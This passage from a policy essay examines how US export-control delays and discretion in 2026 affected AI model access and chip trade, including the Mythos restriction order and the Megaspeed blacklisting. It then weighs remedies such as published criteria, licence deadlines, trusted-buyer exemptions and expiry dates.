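Defenders lost time under the controls. If open-weight models take four to seven months to match the best closed ones at hacking, an organisation locked out of Mythos for 18 days lost 8 to 15 percent of its head start. Selected American organisations lost only two weeks, but Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners when the controls ended. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the European Union spent weeks negotiating access to Mythos, received an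 offer in early June and lost it within days.

Foreign governments took the order as a warning. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for technological sovereignty, called it "another wake-up call", and some European lawmakers complained that Washington had a "kill switch". In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (2026), the former acting commerce secretary Cameron Kerry compares the reaction to the aftermath of Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance. He recalls that European customers looked for alternatives to American technology, and that distrust persisted even after the US government adopted new safeguards.

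Competitors used the order in their marketing. The day after it was issued, the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 and advertised that customers anywhere could run it themselves. The Japanese company Sakana promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Z.ai must have trained its model before the order, so the order changed how the company advertised the model but not how soon it arrived. Nobody has shown how many customers switched permanently. The incident may still have made some governments more willing to pay for an alternative, and a country that builds one will be less exposed to the next American delay.

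### Slow licences and hurried approvals

The June order was at least visible. BIS can also change how quickly it processes ordinary licences, and outsiders may not notice for months.

Bloomberg's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (April 2026) reported that staff departures and a lack of policy direction were holding up licences while BIS took on more work. In the July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that the Commerce Department as a whole had lost about 20 percent of its staff, but she had to ask how many people had left BIS. She also noted that BIS had processed 30,500 applications in 2025, a fifth fewer than its average for 2019 to 2023.

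Warren cited reports that officials were holding routine applications indefinitely, despite the 90-day deadline, and that Kessler might be adding to the delays by personally reviewing the documents. She is the committee's senior Democrat and relied largely on news stories with unnamed sources, so these are allegations for BIS to answer. But they fit the accounts of stalled applications that exporters gave CSIS. Kessler defends careful review.

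Yet Kessler pressed staff to speed up approvals of H200 sales to China, three people told The Information. BIS approved the first 21 applications within about six months, while more than half of the firms in the CSIS survey reported longer average reviews. This comparison probably overstates the difference because it leaves out H200 applications still waiting in May.

Staff shortages can't fully explain this pattern, because an understaffed office still has to choose which applications to handle first, and its leaders reportedly put a contested sale to China near the front. That wasn't necessarily improper, since President Trump had announced that he would allow H200 sales and Kessler was carrying out the decision. But it means that the length of a delay can depend more on what an administration wants to sell than on how dangerous the item is. A buyer of laboratory equipment might wait longer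 than a buyer of AI chips without posing a greater risk.

### The delay over Megaspeed

BIS can also be slow to impose a restriction, which lets a buyer under suspicion keep trading. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, was one of Nvidia's larger customers. US investigators spent more than a year examining whether it had passed advanced chips to China, and the Justice Department opened a criminal inquiry (Stanciuc 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

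On November 13, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, the main US trade blacklist. Reuters' *Bessent Blames Lutnick for Not Blacklisting Nvidia Partner Megaspeed* (2026) reported him as saying that Commerce, which was in charge, did not favour the listing. *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* (Rogelberg, 2026) quoted him as saying, "Commerce has the pen." Axios reported that Bessent had confronted Lutnick about the delay at a White House meeting, but Commerce denies that he did.

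BIS listed Megaspeed and six other firms ten days after Bessent's interview. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that BIS cited a significant risk that the firms would help divert advanced chips. The timing suggests that BIS acted sooner because of public pressure, although it may already have been preparing the listing. Officials can also have good reasons to wait, such as gathering enough evidence or avoiding interference with a criminal case.

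Commerce has no formal power to block a listing alone, because a committee of several departments can add a company by majority vote. But Commerce chairs the committee, and BIS, which is part of Commerce, publishes the listing, so the vote may have little effect if Commerce doesn't act on it.

The wait probably had a limited effect on Nvidia's sales, because the company says it chose to stop supplying Megaspeed in June 2025. But until Megaspeed was listed, other American firms could sell it many products without a licence, including spare parts and updates for equipment it already had.

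BIS also hesitated to list companies other than Megaspeed. Warren's letter cites a Reuters report that BIS had declined to add more than 100 companies that officials considered security risks. She wrote that it had added none since October 9, 2025, compared with 465 entries in 2023, though one of her questions refers to four additions in 2026. BIS had also changed the United Arab Emirates' status so that the Emirati company G42 could buy advanced chips without a licence. In November, *Commerce Department under pressure for delaying export controls on Nvidia chips* (Robbins, Schmitz and Larson, 2026) described scrutiny of the department for clearing Chinese companies to handle Nvidia chips over the objections of cabinet officials and intelligence agencies.

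This is good evidence that ordinary exports slowed while BIS moved quickly on some contested exports and hesitated to restrict others. It doesn't show that anyone planned this. Planned or not, the result is poor for a government that wants to use friction against proliferation, because some of the delay fell on trade that few people considered dangerous.

### Delay as hidden policy

Moynihan, Herd and Harvey's work on administrative burden helps explain why such delays are hard to challenge. They found that the burden on Medicaid applicants in Wisconsin changed under three governors, in line with each governor's political philosophy. They call this "hidden politics" because a governor can change who gets a benefit by changing the procedure, without an open debate about who deserves it. Herd and Moynihan developed the argument in a 2018 book subtitled *Policymaking by Other Means*.

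Export licensing offers similar opportunities. BIS must give its reasons for denying a licence, but not for holding an application. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the office is slow on purpose or because it has lost too many staff.

Courts offer little help against delays, and a short delay can cause damage and end before a judge rules on it. The Export Control Reform Act exempts licensing decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on judicial review, which people normally use to ask a court to order an agency to act. A company can still argue that officials have violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued over the June order, arguing that officials had exceeded their powers. Commerce withdrew the order before the month ended, which probably left the court little to decide.

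An informal request is even harder to contest. In late June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. OpenAI shared the partners' names with officials, and Sam Altman said publicly that he did not think the process was ideal. An excluded customer would have had no order to challenge. OpenAI had good reason to agree because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

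Discretion also favours companies that can reach the people who exercise it. Anthropic spent two weeks negotiating with officials and could offer them staff and computing power. A small developer might have had neither the contacts nor anything to offer. Chatham House observed that the first organisations to get Mythos back were all American and mostly large. YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) makes the more serious allegation that Commerce investigators were told to clear contact with Nvidia through Kessler after a lawyer for the company called him. YAC News is a little-known outlet, Commerce has not said who gave the instruction, and the timing doesn't prove that the call led to it.

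The comparison with welfare is limited because most chip exporters have lawyers and lobbyists, while someone who loses health insurance because of a confusing form may have no one to turn to. Officials may also have to keep some reasons for a delay secret to protect intelligence sources. But secrecy makes it harder to check whether the delay has any security purpose, and those hurt most by the delay may be small exporters or foreign hospitals with no influence in Washington.

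### Published criteria

Officials could announce in advance which findings would lead to a restriction. Hoefer notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests frontier models, but that no published standard links its results to consequences. Companies therefore can't tell whether a given result means a warning, a licence requirement or nothing at all.

Anthropic and several other companies are drafting criteria for judging bypasses: how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same work. A government that used these criteria might not have imposed a delay in June. That result would suit Anthropic, so an independent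 body should have the final say over the criteria.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead define the capabilities that concern it and publish a control under 0Y521, a temporary category of its export list. The control would apply to every company with such a model, not only the one that received a letter. A listing there lapses after a year unless BIS extends it.

Publishing limits reduces the delay they cause because companies can design products to fall just below them, as Nvidia did with the A800. The limits also take time to write and may miss unforeseen dangers. Keeping them secret would make them harder to evade, but customers and developers couldn't plan for them. Officials could compromise by publishing the kinds of harm that trigger a restriction and keeping the exact test questions secret.

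### Deadlines

The 90-day deadline for export licences would protect applicants better if a licence took effect automatically when officials missed it. BIS could then no longer delay a sale indefinitely by ignoring the application.

Automatic approval would be dangerous for the most sensitive items, especially at an agency that is losing staff. A buyer with something to hide could submit a complicated application and hope officials ran out of time. Carpenter and colleagues' work on drug approvals also suggests that deadlines can push reviewers to decide before they are ready. One solution would be that, when the deadline passes, low-risk goods are automatically approved and sensitive ones are automatically referred to a more senior committee, with a written explanation to the applicant. This would give up nearly all open-ended delay on ordinary trade but keep some for sensitive items.

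Lobbying can change the length of a deadline. The White House reportedly considered 90 days for the voluntary model reviews it created in June, but cut this to 30 after lobbying. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier, so 90 days would have covered about half of that lag or more, while 30 days covers a quarter at most.

### Trusted buyers and identity checks

Exempting trusted buyers lets officials delay everyone else without holding up the organisations that need a model most. Suppose 1,000 organisations each have to wait 90 days for a new model, and five of them are fronts for attackers. Exempting 800 honest organisations would cut the total waiting time for honest organisations by about four-fifths without giving any of the fronts earlier access. But if one front got onto the trusted list, it would have the model on the first day, and the delay would no longer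 protect anyone from that group.

Exemptions can also favour large companies that officials already know. A published application process would help, particularly if hospitals, small security firms and allied governments could apply on the same terms as American corporations.

Identity checks could have made the June order much narrower by letting Anthropic keep serving Americans. Law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI companies to consider whether they need controls that establish their users' nationality. But nationality is a crude guide to danger, since a rule based on it would exclude most of the world's defenders and still admit American criminals. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that up to 70 percent of the technical staff at leading American AI companies were born abroad. Some of them are now US citizens, but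 such an order could still bar many engineers from using the model they build.

Checking people before they use a particular risky function would make more sense. Anyone could use a model for ordinary programming, but only a verified security professional could use it to write a working cyberattack. DNA companies do something similar when they ask for more documents from a customer who orders a dangerous sequence. Most users would face no delay, but the check might barely slow someone with a stolen identity.

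These checks can't be enforced on downloaded models. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* describes this as a limit on American control in general. The checks also require users to hand over personal information, which may deter a journalist or a security researcher in a repressive country.

### Expiry dates

The June order had no end date, so Anthropic didn't know whether the shutdown would last a week or a year, and its customers could not decide whether to wait or switch. If Commerce had announced that the requirement would lapse after 30 days unless officials publicly justified an extension, customers could at least have planned for a month without the models.

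If officials set an end date, attackers know how long to wait, and the delay may end before the danger has passed. The new classifier took Anthropic less than three weeks, but a hospital network can't replace its old equipment in a month. Officials could tie each extension to a specific defensive task, such as patching a list of critical flaws, and explain what remained to be done. They could then no longer prolong a delay through inaction.

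Renewals could still become routine unless Congress or an independent reviewer checks whether defenders are using the time. That check would require experts who understand both the model and the systems at risk. The other safeguards also need people to write the criteria, answer applications before the deadline and vet the trusted buyers, so an agency that loses staff may find it easier to go back to sending letters.
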